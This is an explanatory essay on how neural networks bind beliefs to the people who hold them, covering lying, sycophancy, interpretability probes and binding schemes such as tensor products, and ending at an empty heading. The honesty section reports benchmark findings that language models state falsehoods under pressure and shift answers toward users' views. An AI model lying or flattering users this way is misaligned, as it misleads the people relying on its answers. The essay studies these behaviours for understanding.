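# How neural networks attach beliefs to agents, and what that means for honesty

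## What it means to hold, attribute and assert a belief

Belief attribution means assigning a belief to a particular person or other agent, as in "Anna believes that the cup is blue". People do this constantly when they explain and predict one another's behaviour. Large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, have to do something similar whenever they process a story or conversation in which people disagree. A network that records the beliefs but not who holds them will make mistakes about the people, the facts, or both. Cognitive scientists use the word *binding* for recording which items belong together, such as a colour and an object, or a belief and a person.

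Suppose Anna believes that a cup is blue and Ben believes that it is red. The cup is in fact red. A language model has processed a text that contains all of this, and a user asks it about the cup. The correct answer to "What colour does Anna think it is?" is "blue", and the correct answer to "What colour is it?" is "red". When the model answers the second question, it takes a position of its own, and the user may have an opinion too. Anna, Ben, the user and the model could therefore each hold a belief about whether the cup is blue or red.

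### Holder, attitude and content

Philosophers call beliefs, desires, hopes and fears *propositional attitudes*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes the classical view of Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, on which an attitude is a psychological relation between a subject and a proposition, and a proposition is something that can be true or false. A belief report such as "Anna believes that the cup is blue" therefore has three parts. The holder is the agent who has the attitude (Anna), the attitude is how the holder relates to the content (believing), and the content is what the holder believes (that the cup is blue).

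"Anna believes that the cup is blue" is a true report of a false belief, because the cup is red. Replacing "Anna" with "Ben" makes the report false, since Ben doesn't believe this. Replacing "believes that the cup is blue" with "wants the cup to be blue" attributes a desire to Anna instead of a mistaken belief. Replacing "blue" with "red" attributes a correct belief to her. The most consequential change is deleting "Anna believes that", which turns a true statement about Anna into a false statement about the cup.

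Beliefs and desires differ in what is called direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, whereas the world is supposed to match a desire. If the cup is red, Anna is mistaken to believe it is blue, but if she wants a blue cup, the cup is what falls short. Different holders can also share the same content. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we and Galileo believe the same thing when we believe that the earth moves, even if he put it in Italian. If Anna and the user both believe the cup is blue, a network has to link that content to each of them. The content of a belief can itself be a belief report, as when Ben believes that Anna believes the cup is blue. He may be right about what she believes and still disagree with her about the cup.

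### Interpreting AI systems through their attitudes

Interpretability research tries to explain what an AI system is doing in terms people can understand, often by examining its internal mechanisms. Much of this work looks for patterns of activity that represent concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues that concepts leave out much of what we need to know. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition is still not enough, because a system can relate to it in different ways. A system that believes a war has occurred is very different from one that has that war as a goal.

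Chalmers calls the search for such attitudes propositional interpretability. Its central challenge, which he calls thought logging, is to build a tool that takes the computational facts about an AI system and lists the system's attitudes over time. His toy log for a chess player lists the goal of winning the game, then a judgement, held with credence (degree of belief) 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. Every entry in such a log records an attitude of the system. Anna's belief would therefore appear within the content of one of the system's judgements, as in "Judge: Anna believes that the cup is blue". This entry is consistent with "Judge: the cup is red", but without the words "Anna believes that", the two would contradict each other.

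*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) finds no consensus on whether language models have beliefs. Chalmers avoids this dispute by using a looser notion of attitude, under which even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a goal of 70 degrees.

### One wrong answer, five causes

Suppose the user asks what colour the cup is and the model wrongly answers "blue". The answer is inaccurate, since accuracy means asserting only what is true. Honesty means asserting only what one believes, so the answer is also dishonest if the model does not believe the cup is blue. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) counts a language model's answer to a factual question as its belief if nothing pressures it to lie and its answers to related questions agree.

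The model may have the colour wrong, perhaps because the text misled it or an early sentence about the cup outweighed a later one. It then believes "blue" and answers "blue", which is an honest mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the example of a man who states that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. If he does not believe the statement is false, he is not lying, even if the enemy has no such weapons.

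Lying requires more than this. Under the traditional definition in the same entry, the speaker must make a statement, believe it to be false, address it to another person and intend that person to believe it. The model would be lying if it believed the cup was red and answered "blue" to make the user believe it was blue. A lie can happen to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade happens to be there.

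The intention condition is awkward to apply to a machine. Ren and colleagues keep it in their definition but do not test for it separately. Instead, they write scenarios in which a false statement could plausibly mislead somebody, and they count a lie wherever the model's statement under pressure differs from the belief it gave under neutral questioning. They score accuracy on the belief rather than the statement, so a model can be accurate but dishonest. Across 27 models from early 2025 and before, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60).

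Or perhaps the user wrote "I'm fairly sure it's blue", and a model that would otherwise have answered "red" answered "blue". This is sycophancy, a change of answer towards the user's stated view without good reason. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) requires a cue from the user, a shift towards that cue, and a resulting loss of what the paper calls epistemic integrity, such as the omission of a correction that the user needed. The third condition excludes sensible changes of mind. If the user reports having just repainted the cup, "blue" may well be the better answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) adds that such a change should be judged by the support available at the time, since credible evidence can point to a wrong answer and an unsupported assertion can happen to be true. Whether a change is sycophantic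 therefore depends on what caused it. The model's belief may have changed along with its answer, in which case the model is honestly mistaken. If the belief stayed the same, the answer comes close to a lie.

The model might also answer "blue" because the user has asked it to play Anna in a scene. Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models applies honesty norms only to sincere assertions, which are genuine first-person claims that something is true. A performative assertion, which both sides know does not express the speaker's own view, does not violate these norms. Under the same guidance, Claude can also explain what a tarot card means without endorsing tarot, because the framework of the answer is obvious.

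The remaining cause, and the least familiar, is a failure to link a belief to the person who holds it. The model has registered that the cup is red and that Anna thinks it is blue. It isn't trying to deceive anyone, the user has expressed no opinion, and nobody is playing a role. Yet when asked what colour the cup is, the model answers "blue", even though both pieces of information in the network were correct. How often real models do this is an empirical question, and what it would mean for an otherwise honest model is a further one.

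Existing schemes have no obvious place for such an answer. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) sorts statements into four kinds by whether they are honest and whether they are true. It calls an honest falsehood an "erroneous truth" and a dishonest truth an "erroneous lie". The formalism cannot represent a speaker who believes neither the statement nor its negation, so it excludes bullshit in the philosophers' sense. Its categories also do not distinguish statements by whose belief the words came from.

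### The false-belief task

Developmental psychologists devised a test in the early 1980s to find out whether young children can distinguish another person's belief from the facts. In one version, Anna puts a blue cup in a cupboard and leaves the room. While she is away, Ben paints it red. When she comes back, the experimenter asks the child what colour Anna thinks the cup is. The correct answer is "blue". A child who answers "red" has made an egocentric error, which means attributing one's own belief, or the facts, to someone who believes otherwise.

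The test works only if Anna's belief is false. If Anna had stayed and watched Ben paint, "red" would be correct, and a child who only reports the facts would pass. Experimenters usually also ask what colour the cup was originally and what colour it is now, to check that the child has followed the story.

The question about the present colour can also reveal the opposite failure, an altercentric error, in which someone else's belief influences one's own judgement of the facts without being treated as evidence. A child would make this error if they saw the cup being painted and still called it blue because Anna thinks it is. Relying on Anna's belief would be reasonable if she were the only witness, but she is the one person known to have missed the change.

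A correct answer to the belief question doesn't show how a language model reached it. Stories of this type are common in the text that models learn from, and a rule such as "give the first colour mentioned" would also produce "blue" in the version above. Researchers therefore look at what happens inside the model.

### What happens inside a language model

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer revises the list at every position. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations, while its weights are numbers fixed by training that stay the same from one text to the next. Chalmers suggests that standing beliefs, such as that Paris is the capital of France, would be stored in the weights and currently active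 ones in the activations. Anna and her cup are new to the model, so whatever it records about them while reading has to be in the activations.

Attention moves information between positions by letting one position read from others. In the usual chatbot design, a position can read only from itself and earlier positions. The reading position computes a query q, and each position it can read from has a key k and a value v. The reading position gives each value a weight proportional to exp(q·k/√d), where d is the number of entries in the key, and adds the weighted values to get the information it takes in. In "Anna thinks the cup is blue", attention can bring information from "Anna" to the position of "blue". If a question about Anna follows, attention can bring the colour to the end of the question. The model uses the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. The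 system picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

A conversation reaches the model as one such sequence. Markers divide it into messages and give each a role. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), the roles include the application's developer, the user and the assistant, and the application sets them, not the model. The user's remark that the cup is blue and the assistant's earlier statement that it is red are therefore in the same sequence as the story about Anna and Ben. The network has to infer from the markers and wording who made each claim.

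### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a piece of information from a model's activations. Friedman and Duede describe the usual procedure. Researchers run sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" through a model, record the activations at one layer and label them "true" or "false". They train the probe on only the activations and labels, then test it on new cases. To look for Anna's belief, researchers would run many stories with different colours through the model and train a probe to predict the colour that Anna has in mind.

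A successful probe shows that information is present in a form the classifier can extract, but it may not be the information the probe was meant to find. If Anna's colour always comes first in the stories, the probe may have learned to detect the first colour. Friedman and Duede describe a well-known probe for truth that was trained on affirmative sentences and failed on negated ones, so it had not found truth in general. A model may also carry information that it never uses. Shapira and colleagues note that a representation can predict a behaviour without helping to cause it.

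Only a causal intervention can show that a network uses information in its activations. The researcher changes the activations and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give an example from Anthropic's work on Claude Haiku 3.5. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated an internal feature associated with Texas and answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld stress the limitation that the features came from a substitute network that imitates the original, but the changed answer came from the original model.

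In the cup example, a researcher could write a second story in which Anna thinks the cup is green, and copy activations from the network's run on that story into its run on the story where she thinks it is blue. If the answer to "What does Anna think?" changes to "green" but the answer to "What colour is the cup?" stays "red", the copied activations carry the colour as Anna's belief. If both answers change to "green", the activations carry a colour that the network can also use as the cup's actual colour.

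An intervention can show that an internal state affects a model's output without showing what attitude the model takes toward the state's content. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built something close to an early version of a thought log. One copy of a model describes an activation in English, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The descriptions sometimes include false details about the text, at a rate that does not fall with training, according to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026). Editing them can still change the model's output to some extent. The researchers edited a description so that a planned rhyme on "rabbit" became one on "mouse", then steered the model with the resulting difference in the rebuilt activation. This changed the rhyme about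 half the time.

In another test they edited a description so that even numbers would bring a penalty instead of a reward, and the model's choices changed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as a change in the model's perception of what will earn a reward. Šekrst and Geld object that a representation of the task instructions, or a mere tendency towards certain outputs, would respond to the steering in the same way. Friedman and Duede similarly worry that current probes are too coarse to tell whether a model believes a claim or only *accepts* it, treating it as good enough to act on for present purposes. They propose varying the evidence and the practical stakes separately, since belief should follow the evidence and acceptance should shift with the stakes.

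## The binding problem and the proposed solutions

A network that has processed the story of the cup needs to record two people, two colours, and which colour goes with which person. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, treats this as attaching a value to a variable. "The colour Anna thinks the cup is" is the variable, and "blue" is its value. A neural network has no obvious place to store such pairs, because each unit carries only a number. The binding problem is the difficulty of fitting several pairs into one pattern of numbers without mixing them up.

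Binding differs from association. "Salt" brings "pepper" to mind because people have often encountered the two together, and the link does not depend on any particular salt or pepper. If Anna always wears blue, a network may associate her with blue. If she thinks the cup is red in a story, the network has to bind that belief to her despite the association.

Binding also differs from storing a fact in long-term memory. Training stores facts through many small changes to a network's weights, whereas the network has to take in Anna's belief from a single reading. Cer and O'Reilly, in *Neural Mechanisms of Binding in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, propose that the brain divides this work between regions. The posterior cortex learns general knowledge slowly. The hippocampus quickly forms lasting records of whole episodes, which is how passing a grocery store can remind someone that they ran out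 of milk that morning. The prefrontal cortex keeps information active while a task needs it and replaces it when circumstances change. A binding may therefore end up in long-term memory, but only after it has formed. Vision researchers draw a related distinction between object types and object tokens, which Smith (1998) describes in *The Priming of Visual Feature Integration and Illusory Conjunctions*. For example, a type is the stored knowledge used to recognise cups in general, and a token is a temporary record of the cup now in view, with its colour and other properties.

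### Why adding is not enough

Let Anna = (1, 0), Ben = (0, 1), blue = (1, 0) and red = (0, 1). The simplest way to hold several things in one pattern is to add them up. For "Anna-blue, Ben-red" the sum is

(1, 0) + (1, 0) + (0, 1) + (0, 1) = (2, 2).

For "Anna-red, Ben-blue" it is

(1, 0) + (0, 1) + (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (2, 2).

The two stories leave the network in the same state, so nothing that reads this state can distinguish them. Giving Anna and blue different numbers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose people get the first two entries of a longer vector and colours get the last two. "Anna-blue" becomes (1, 0, 1, 0) and "Ben-red" becomes (0, 1, 0, 1), which add up to (1, 1, 1, 1). The swapped pairs, "Anna-red" (1, 0, 0, 1) and "Ben-blue" (0, 1, 1, 0), have the same sum. The sum preserves which people and colours are present but not how they are paired. Researchers call this the superposition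 catastrophe. Cer and O'Reilly give a visual example in which a red triangle and a blue square activate the same four units (red, blue, triangle, square) as a blue triangle and a red square.

A brute-force solution is to have one unit for every combination, including one for "Anna thinks blue". With 100 people and 100 colours, this takes 10,000 units. Adding 1,000 kinds of object raises the number to 10 million, and including what each person thinks each other person thinks multiplies it by 100 again. Most of these units would represent combinations the network had never encountered. Cer and O'Reilly defend a version that needs fewer units. Each unit responds to several simple combinations, for instance to anything that is round and blue or square and red, and the pattern of activity across many units identifies the object. They concede that a network needs a lot of training to form these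 units, which is one reason they attribute rapid binding to the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex instead.

### Tensor products

Smolensky's solution is to multiply before adding. The tensor product of a holder and a content, written holder ⊗ content, is a grid containing every entry of the first vector times every entry of the second. For Anna ⊗ blue, the grid has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). For Ben ⊗ red, the rows are (0, 0) and (0, 1). Adding the two grids gives

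| | blue entry | red entry |
|---|---|---|
| first holder entry | 1 | 0 |
| second holder entry | 0 | 1 |

The swapped story puts the ones in the other two corners, so the network can now tell the stories apart.

To retrieve Anna's belief, the network multiplies the grid by Anna's vector, a step called unbinding. The result is 1 times the top row plus 0 times the bottom row, which is (1, 0), or blue. Multiplying by Ben's vector gives (0, 1), or red.

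In this example, each person has their own row of the grid. Smolensky calls such a reserved space a register, and notes that most neural networks of the time used registers to represent structured data. His example is NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. Its input was a string of seven letters, with a separate pool of units for each position. Registers are a special case of the tensor product, in which no two holders' vectors are nonzero in the same entry. The general method also works when every unit takes part in representing every holder, but this introduces problems.

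Suppose that Ben is somewhat like Anna, with the vector (0.6, 0.8). Ben ⊗ red now has the rows (0, 0.6) and (0, 0.8), and the combined grid has the rows (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8). Multiplying by Anna's vector gives (1, 0.6), which is blue plus 0.6 red, so the result for Anna includes part of Ben's belief. Similar holders interfere with each other because unbinding with a holder *a* returns the sum of all the recorded contents, each multiplied by the overlap (the dot product) between *a* and that content's own holder. Here, blue is multiplied by Anna's overlap with herself, which is 1, and red by her overlap with Ben, which is 0.6.

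A network can avoid this if it has the vectors of everyone in the story. It can then replace Anna's vector with (1, −0.75), which has an overlap of 1 with Anna and 0 with Ben. Applied to the grid, this gives (1, 0.6 − 0.6) = (1, 0), which is pure blue. The correction becomes more sensitive to error as the holders' vectors become more similar. If Ben were (0.96, 0.28), the network would need about (1, −3.43), which would more than triple any error in the bottom row. The correction also stops being exact when there are more holders than entries in their vectors, so a network with two-entry vectors can separate two people exactly but not three. In Smolensky's analysis, the network can extract every component exactly up to this limit, and performance declines gradually above it.

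The larger drawback is the size of the grid. If the holder and content vectors have 1,000 entries each, the grid has a million. "Ben thinks that Anna thinks the cup is blue" requires Ben ⊗ Anna ⊗ blue, which has a billion. Distinguishing what Anna believes from what she wants adds another factor to the product, for the attitude.

Attention in language models is mathematically close to unbinding. If the query is Anna's vector, the keys are the holders and the values are the colours, then multiplying each value by the overlap of its key with the query is the calculation above. Attention differs in that it weights matches exponentially, which suppresses the weaker ones. Scores of 10 for Anna and 6 for Ben give weights of about 98% and 2%, whereas the plain overlaps of 1 and 0.6 would give Ben's colour more than a third of the weight.

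### Compressed vectors

Tony Plate's *Holographic Reduced Representations* (1995) keeps the multiplication but compresses the result to the length of the original vectors. The operation, circular convolution, sums the grid of products along its diagonals, wrapping around at the edges. For vectors with two entries, it turns (a, b) and (c, d) into (ac + bd, ad + bc).

"Anna-blue, Ben-red" now comes to (2, 0), and the swapped story comes to (0, 2). Combining the memory with a holder again recovers that holder's colour. When the memory is (2, 0), combining it with Anna gives (2, 0), which is blue at double strength, and combining it with Ben gives (0, 2), which is red at double strength.

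However, the compression loses information. "Anna-blue" and "Ben-red" each come to (1, 0) on their own, so a network that has recorded only Anna's belief would return red if queried about Ben, although it has recorded nothing about him. Plate addresses this by using long vectors of random numbers, which makes such exact collisions very unlikely. The readout is then a noisy version of the right colour, and a further step matches it to the closest stored colour.

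With random vectors, interference grows with the number of pairs stored. Two random vectors of length 1 with 100 entries typically overlap by about 0.1, so a single other pair adds little noise. Together, 25 other pairs add noise of about 0.5, half as strong as the right answer. Capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of entries in each vector.

Nesting takes no extra space, since combining Ben with "Anna-blue" gives another vector of the same length. But circular convolution gives the same result in any order, so "Ben thinks that Anna thinks the cup is blue" gets the same vector as "Anna thinks that Ben thinks the cup is blue". This is a serious flaw in a system meant to track who believes what about whom. Telling the two apart requires an extra device, such as a fixed reshuffling of the vector's entries at each level.

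### Synchronous firing

Another family of solutions uses the timing of neural firing. Christoph von der Malsburg proposed in *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function* (1981) that neurons mark features as belonging together by firing together. In the cup example, the units for Anna and blue fire at one moment, the units for Ben and red fire at the next, and the cycle repeats. This scheme can represent new pairs without adding units.

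The number of pairs depends on how many distinct moments fit into a cycle. If a cycle lasts 25 milliseconds and each group of neurons needs five milliseconds, five pairs fit. Shastri and Ajjanagadde built a reasoning system on this principle in *From Simple Associations to Systematic Reasoning* (1993) and put the limit at around ten entities. In Hummel and Holyoak's model of analogy, *Distributed Representations of Structure* (1997), the limit is four to six pairs. Both groups see the limit as a strength of their model because human working memory is similarly small. Nested beliefs are awkward to represent this way. For Ben's belief about Anna's belief, Anna has to fire with blue, and that combination has to fire with Ben, but if all three fire together, the timing doesn't show whose belief is about whose. Hummel and Holyoak's model handles this by treating the inner statement as a single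 unit while it processes the outer one.

Cer and O'Reilly criticise synchrony because its bindings are transient, other parts of the brain would have trouble reading them, and the mechanism seems fragile. The bindings disappear when the firing stops, so a person would have no memory of the objects once they were out of sight. Hummel and Holyoak add a separate long-term store with units for particular combinations. Cer and O'Reilly reply that if every experience leaves some trace, this store would soon need a very large number of units. If a more efficient code stores the combinations instead, it is not clear what synchrony contributes.

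A simple task shows why the bindings are hard to read. Suppose someone must press the left button for a red triangle with a blue square, and the right button for a blue triangle with a red square. A neuron choosing the button must take both objects into account, but if it adds up its input over a whole cycle, it gets the same total in both cases. In the cup example, (1, 0, 1, 0) at one moment and (0, 1, 0, 1) at the next add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), which again doesn't show which features belong together. Wiring the neuron to prefer particular combinations would solve this, but synchrony was meant to make such wiring unnecessary. Its defenders answer that synchrony keeps each item's representation the same whatever it is paired with, which helps a system apply what it knows to new combinations.

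### Pointers

Computer programs solve the problem by indirection, which means storing the address of a value next to a name instead of the value itself. Here, one slot would contain blue and another red. Anna's entry would contain "slot 1" and Ben's "slot 2". To find Anna's colour, the network would read her entry and then look in slot 1.

In *Indirection and Symbol-like Processing in the Prefrontal Cortex and Basal Ganglia* (2013), Kriete and colleagues showed how the brain might bind words to roles. In their model, one group of prefrontal neurons holds the address of another group, and the basal ganglia control which groups update and which pass on their contents. They trained the model to store and recall who did what in simple sentences, and it could then handle words in roles it had never seen them in.

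A pointer is small however complicated the belief it points to. Each level of nesting takes one more pointer, so Ben's entry points to a slot that points to Anna's entry. But the network needs machinery for following addresses, and its number of slots is fixed, so a network with four slots can't store a fifth belief without overwriting something. Sharing slots is also risky. If Anna and Carol both think the cup is blue, their entries might both point to slot 1. When Carol learns the truth and the network changes slot 1 to red, it also changes Anna's belief.

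*Neural Blackboard Architectures of Combinatorial Structures in Cognition* (van der Velde and de Kamps, 2006) describes a network that opens temporary connections instead of storing addresses. Each word has a permanent group of neurons. When the network processes a sentence, gates connect these groups to general-purpose groups for nouns, verbs and clauses, and short-term memory circuits hold the gates open. The paths along which activity can then flow represent the sentence's structure. Nested clauses use additional general-purpose groups, and every word needs a potential connection to each group it might have to join.

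In *Neural bases of variable binding in symbolic representations*, Pérez-Guevara (2017) compared the blackboard with tensor products. He treats tensor products as a general framework that covers both Plate's vectors and synchronous firing. Synchronous firing fits because a grid of units by moments is itself a tensor product. He tested the assumption that the pattern for a whole is the sum of the patterns for its parts by scanning people's brains while they read or heard two-syllable nonsense words. Activity in Broca's area, a language region, supported the assumption. The evidence from auditory regions was weak, and activity in an area that specialises in written words went against it, consistent with earlier evidence that this area represents words as wholes. His simulations of the blackboard reproduced the general shape of brain activity from two experiments on sentence and phrase processing.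 These results don't settle which mechanism the brain uses.

### Systematicity and Jackendoff's challenges

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn doubted that neural networks could explain thought. They argued that human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. By the same reasoning, anyone who can understand "Anna thinks Ben is wrong" can also understand "Ben thinks Anna is wrong". We should expect this if thoughts, like sentences, have parts that can be rearranged. A network that only learns associations might learn one of these thoughts without the other. They said that a network with rearrangeable parts is just a way of building a symbol system, and adds nothing new to our understanding of thinking.

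Smolensky developed tensor products in response to this argument. The same multiplication binds any holder to any content, so a network that can represent "Anna-blue, Ben-red" can also represent the swapped version. He argued that such a network does more than implement a symbol system, because it processes the whole pattern at once by satisfying many soft constraints in parallel. He expected a mere implementation to be as brittle as the symbolic programs of the time. Fodor and McLaughlin answered in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990) that the parts of a written sentence are physically present whenever the sentence is, whereas Anna's vector is not present in the grid of products and can only be recovered from it. They argued that an absent vector cannot cause the network to behave systematically. They also pointed out that one could wire a network to represent one arrangement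 and not the other, so tensor products permit systematicity without explaining why all human minds have it. This second objection seems to apply equally to symbol systems, since a programmer can also write one that represents only one of the two arrangements.

A more recent position lies between the two camps. In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini argues that some brain representations have a language-like structure, with parts that act as subject and predicate, but that evidence from neuroscience rules out the digital symbol processing Fodor had in mind.

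Some of Smolensky's fellow network researchers also objected. They thought a network with the right learning rule would find its own way to represent sentences, so there was no need to design one. Smolensky doubted that the learning methods of 1990 were powerful enough, and language models have since removed that doubt. His other reply still stands. He argued that even if a network learns to represent sentences, somebody has to explain how it does so, and that merely observing much simpler networks had not been enough.

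The linguist Ray Jackendoff gave modellers a more specific list of problems in *Foundations of Language* (2002). Even a short sentence requires many simultaneous bindings between sounds, grammatical roles and meanings. The same item can occur twice, as in "the blue cup is beside the red cup", where switching on a unit for "cup" does not show that there are two. Rules contain variables that anything can fill, such as "if X did not see the change, X still believes what X believed before". The same structure can be in working memory, when someone first hears a sentence, or in long-term memory, when the sentence is a familiar saying, although working memory presumably consists of activity and long-term memory of connections.

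According to Pérez-Guevara, tensor products and the blackboard can both meet most of these challenges. With tensor products, each cup gets a different role vector, and the grid records cup ⊗ first role plus cup ⊗ second role. On the blackboard, the neurons for "cup" connect to two different noun groups. Tensor products can also handle variables, because the multiplication is the same whatever the vectors are. A simple learning rule meets the last challenge by changing each connection by the product of the activities at its two ends, so a grid of products can exist either as activity or as connection strengths. The number of bindings is a harder challenge, because large numbers of them make a tensor grid enormous and a compressed vector noisy. Synchrony has trouble with repeated items when they are relations instead of objects, so Shastri and Ajjanagadde had to give their network several copies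 of each relation to let it represent two instances of believing at the same time.

### Illusory conjunctions

People sometimes make binding errors that experimenters can measure. *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects* (Treisman and Schmidt, 1982) begins with the example of a red rose, green leaves and a grey vase. Hardly anyone is aware of ever having seen a green rose in such a scene. Treisman and Schmidt's theory held that the visual system analyses colours and shapes separately and needs focused attention to join them. It predicted that people whose attention is elsewhere would sometimes join them wrongly, an error called an illusory conjunction.

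In one experiment, participants briefly saw three coloured letters, such as a pink T, a green N and a brown X, with a digit on either side. They had to report the digits before the letters, which kept them from attending to each letter in turn. Hann (1994), in *Perceived Quality and Number of Illusorily Combined Visual Features*, puts the rate at which they mismatched colours and letters at 39%. Hann also points out that this is lower than it would be if the features were paired at random. Three colours and three letters can pair up in six ways, only one of them correct, so random pairing would produce errors 83% of the time. Even if people attended to one letter properly, random pairing would get the other two wrong half the time.

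People who miss a colour might guess and happen to name another colour on the screen. *Principles of feature integration in visual perception* (Prinzmetal, 1981) describes a search task that controlled for this. Participants looked for a target, such as a red N. Some displays contained a green N and a red X, so a wrong combination would produce the target. Others contained a green N and no red, so only misperceiving a colour would produce it. The experiment used five colours and five letters, which made an erroneous feature as likely to be one in the display as one outside it. Participants wrongly reported the target in 35% of the first kind of display and 22% of the second. The difference of 13 percentage points is better evidence of misbinding than the 39%, which includes some guesses.

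Prinzmetal found the same pattern with plain lines. People reported a plus sign 18.5% of the time when a vertical and a horizontal line appeared in separate circles for less than a tenth of a second on average, compared with 6% when both lines were vertical or both were horizontal. The error was more common when the two lines were in the same row of circles than in different rows (22% versus 15%), although the distance between them was the same. Five of the twelve participants said without being asked that they had seen more pluses or lines than they had been told to expect.

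The role of attention is more doubtful. Treisman and Schmidt found that illusory conjunctions disappeared when participants did not have to report the digits. Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory conjunctions*, objected that removing the digit report also changed how long the display lasted, whether participants knew where to look, and how soon they could answer. Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, argue that most of the illusory conjunctions in the literature are really crowding, which is difficulty making out items that are close together away from the centre of gaze. The rest occur between items far apart, under narrower conditions. In their own experiments, these errors depended on whether the target letter was just inside one of the digits, and hardly at all on where the other letter was. One would not expect this if attention mixed up whatever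 it was spread over. When participants could report the letter before the digits, the effect disappeared in one experiment and shrank in another, so memory explains some of the errors but probably not all.

*Demystifying visual awareness* adds that experimenters choose display times at which people make errors without merely guessing, so the error rates don't show how common these errors are in everyday vision. The errors themselves are harder to dismiss, because most participants in the experiments in *The eye that binds* made more conjunction errors than guessing would predict, though individuals differed widely. Participants made more of these errors for the letter they tended to report first and with more confidence, which is the opposite of what guessing would produce.

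### What binding errors should look like

All the schemes predict swaps between items that are present. When unbinding with Anna's vector goes wrong in a tensor grid, Ben's red leaks in, because red is in the grid and green is not. Synchrony predicts the same if two groups of neurons drift into step, and so do pointers if the network follows the wrong one. Psychologists find such swaps in memory as well as in perception. In the experiments discussed in *Ignoring versus updating in working memory reveal differential roles of attention*, people who had to reproduce the orientation of one remembered item sometimes gave the orientation of another. As *People with higher autistic traits show stronger binding for color–shape associations* notes, their answers cluster around the features of the other items as well as around the correct feature. With compressed vectors, if the noise is large enough,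 the closest match may also be a colour that nobody in the story has mentioned.

Errors should also increase with load. In tensor grids and compressed vectors, they should increase gradually as small overlaps add up. Synchrony and pointers should work well until the moments or slots run out, then fail abruptly. According to *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts*, wrong combinations in the visual system increase exponentially with the number of objects in a neuron's receptive field, the region of the scene it responds to.

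Similarity should matter too, but which similarity matters depends on the scheme. In a tensor grid, leakage occurs between similar holders. Similar contents leak no more than others, but they are harder to tell apart afterwards. With pointers, Anna and Ben could be confused if their addresses were alike, however different they were themselves. In *Effect of feature similarity on illusory conjunctions*, Ivry and Prinzmetal (1991) found more errors between similar colours, such as blue and green, than between dissimilar ones, and a corresponding effect for similar letters. Someone who mistakes green for blue has misperceived the colour rather than misbound it, so Ivry and Prinzmetal repeated the experiments under conditions in which people identified the colours and letters almost perfectly, and the effect remained. Treisman and Schmidt had found no such effect, but they had varied a different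 property from the one that people mixed up. For instance, they tested whether two objects of the same shape were more likely to exchange colours.

Leakage and wrong pointers also produce different errors. A wrong pointer returns Ben's belief in full, and the result looks just like a correct answer. When leakage occurs in a tensor grid, Anna's answer becomes a mixture, while Ben's own colour stays where it was. Hann ran relevant experiments with shapes and colours instead of beliefs. If a vertical and a horizontal line really moved together to form an illusory plus, people should have counted one item fewer, but they did not. They were also less confident about illusory objects than about real ones. On a five-point scale, their confidence averaged 4.93 for real red lines and an estimated 3.87 for illusory ones, compared with 2.70 for false reports that misbinding could not explain. These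 results look more like leakage, which adds a weaker copy and leaves the original in place, than like a wholesale exchange.

Old associations and recent experience can lead to binding errors. Smith showed people a coloured shape just before a display of two others. People made more illusory conjunctions when this preview combined the colour of one with the shape of the other than when it matched one of them exactly. A description in words had a similar effect. Two follow-up experiments with a different kind of preview found no reliable difference, so the effect may be limited.

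A mixture of blue and 0.6 red still contains more blue than red, so a network that picks the stronger colour would get Anna's belief right. But suppose a third person, Carol, has the vector (0.6, −0.8) and also thinks the cup is red. Her vector overlaps with Anna's as much as Ben's does, and their two contributions of red add up. Unbinding with Anna's vector now gives blue plus 1.2 red, so the network would pick red even though Anna's recorded belief is blue.

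The same could happen to the facts. Suppose a network records the cup's actual colour, red, in the same grid, bound to a vector for the world instead of a person. If this vector overlaps with Anna's by 0.6, then unbinding with Anna's vector gives blue plus 0.6 red, and unbinding with the world's gives red plus 0.6 blue. With enough leakage, the network would attribute the facts to Anna when unbinding with her vector (an egocentric error) and report her belief as fact when unbinding with the world's (an altercentric error).

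## Attaching a belief to a person: theory and human evidence

A grid that binds Anna to blue could equally record the colour of her coat. A belief is harder to store. Once a network has recorded that Anna's coat is blue, it can use that fact for any purpose. But if Anna thinks the cup is blue, the network has to store "the cup is blue" without treating it as true, alongside its own record that the cup is red. It also has to represent beliefs about beliefs, such as Anna's belief that Ben thinks the cup is green. Psychologists, linguists and computer scientists were working on these requirements decades before today's chatbots appeared.

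### Decoupling

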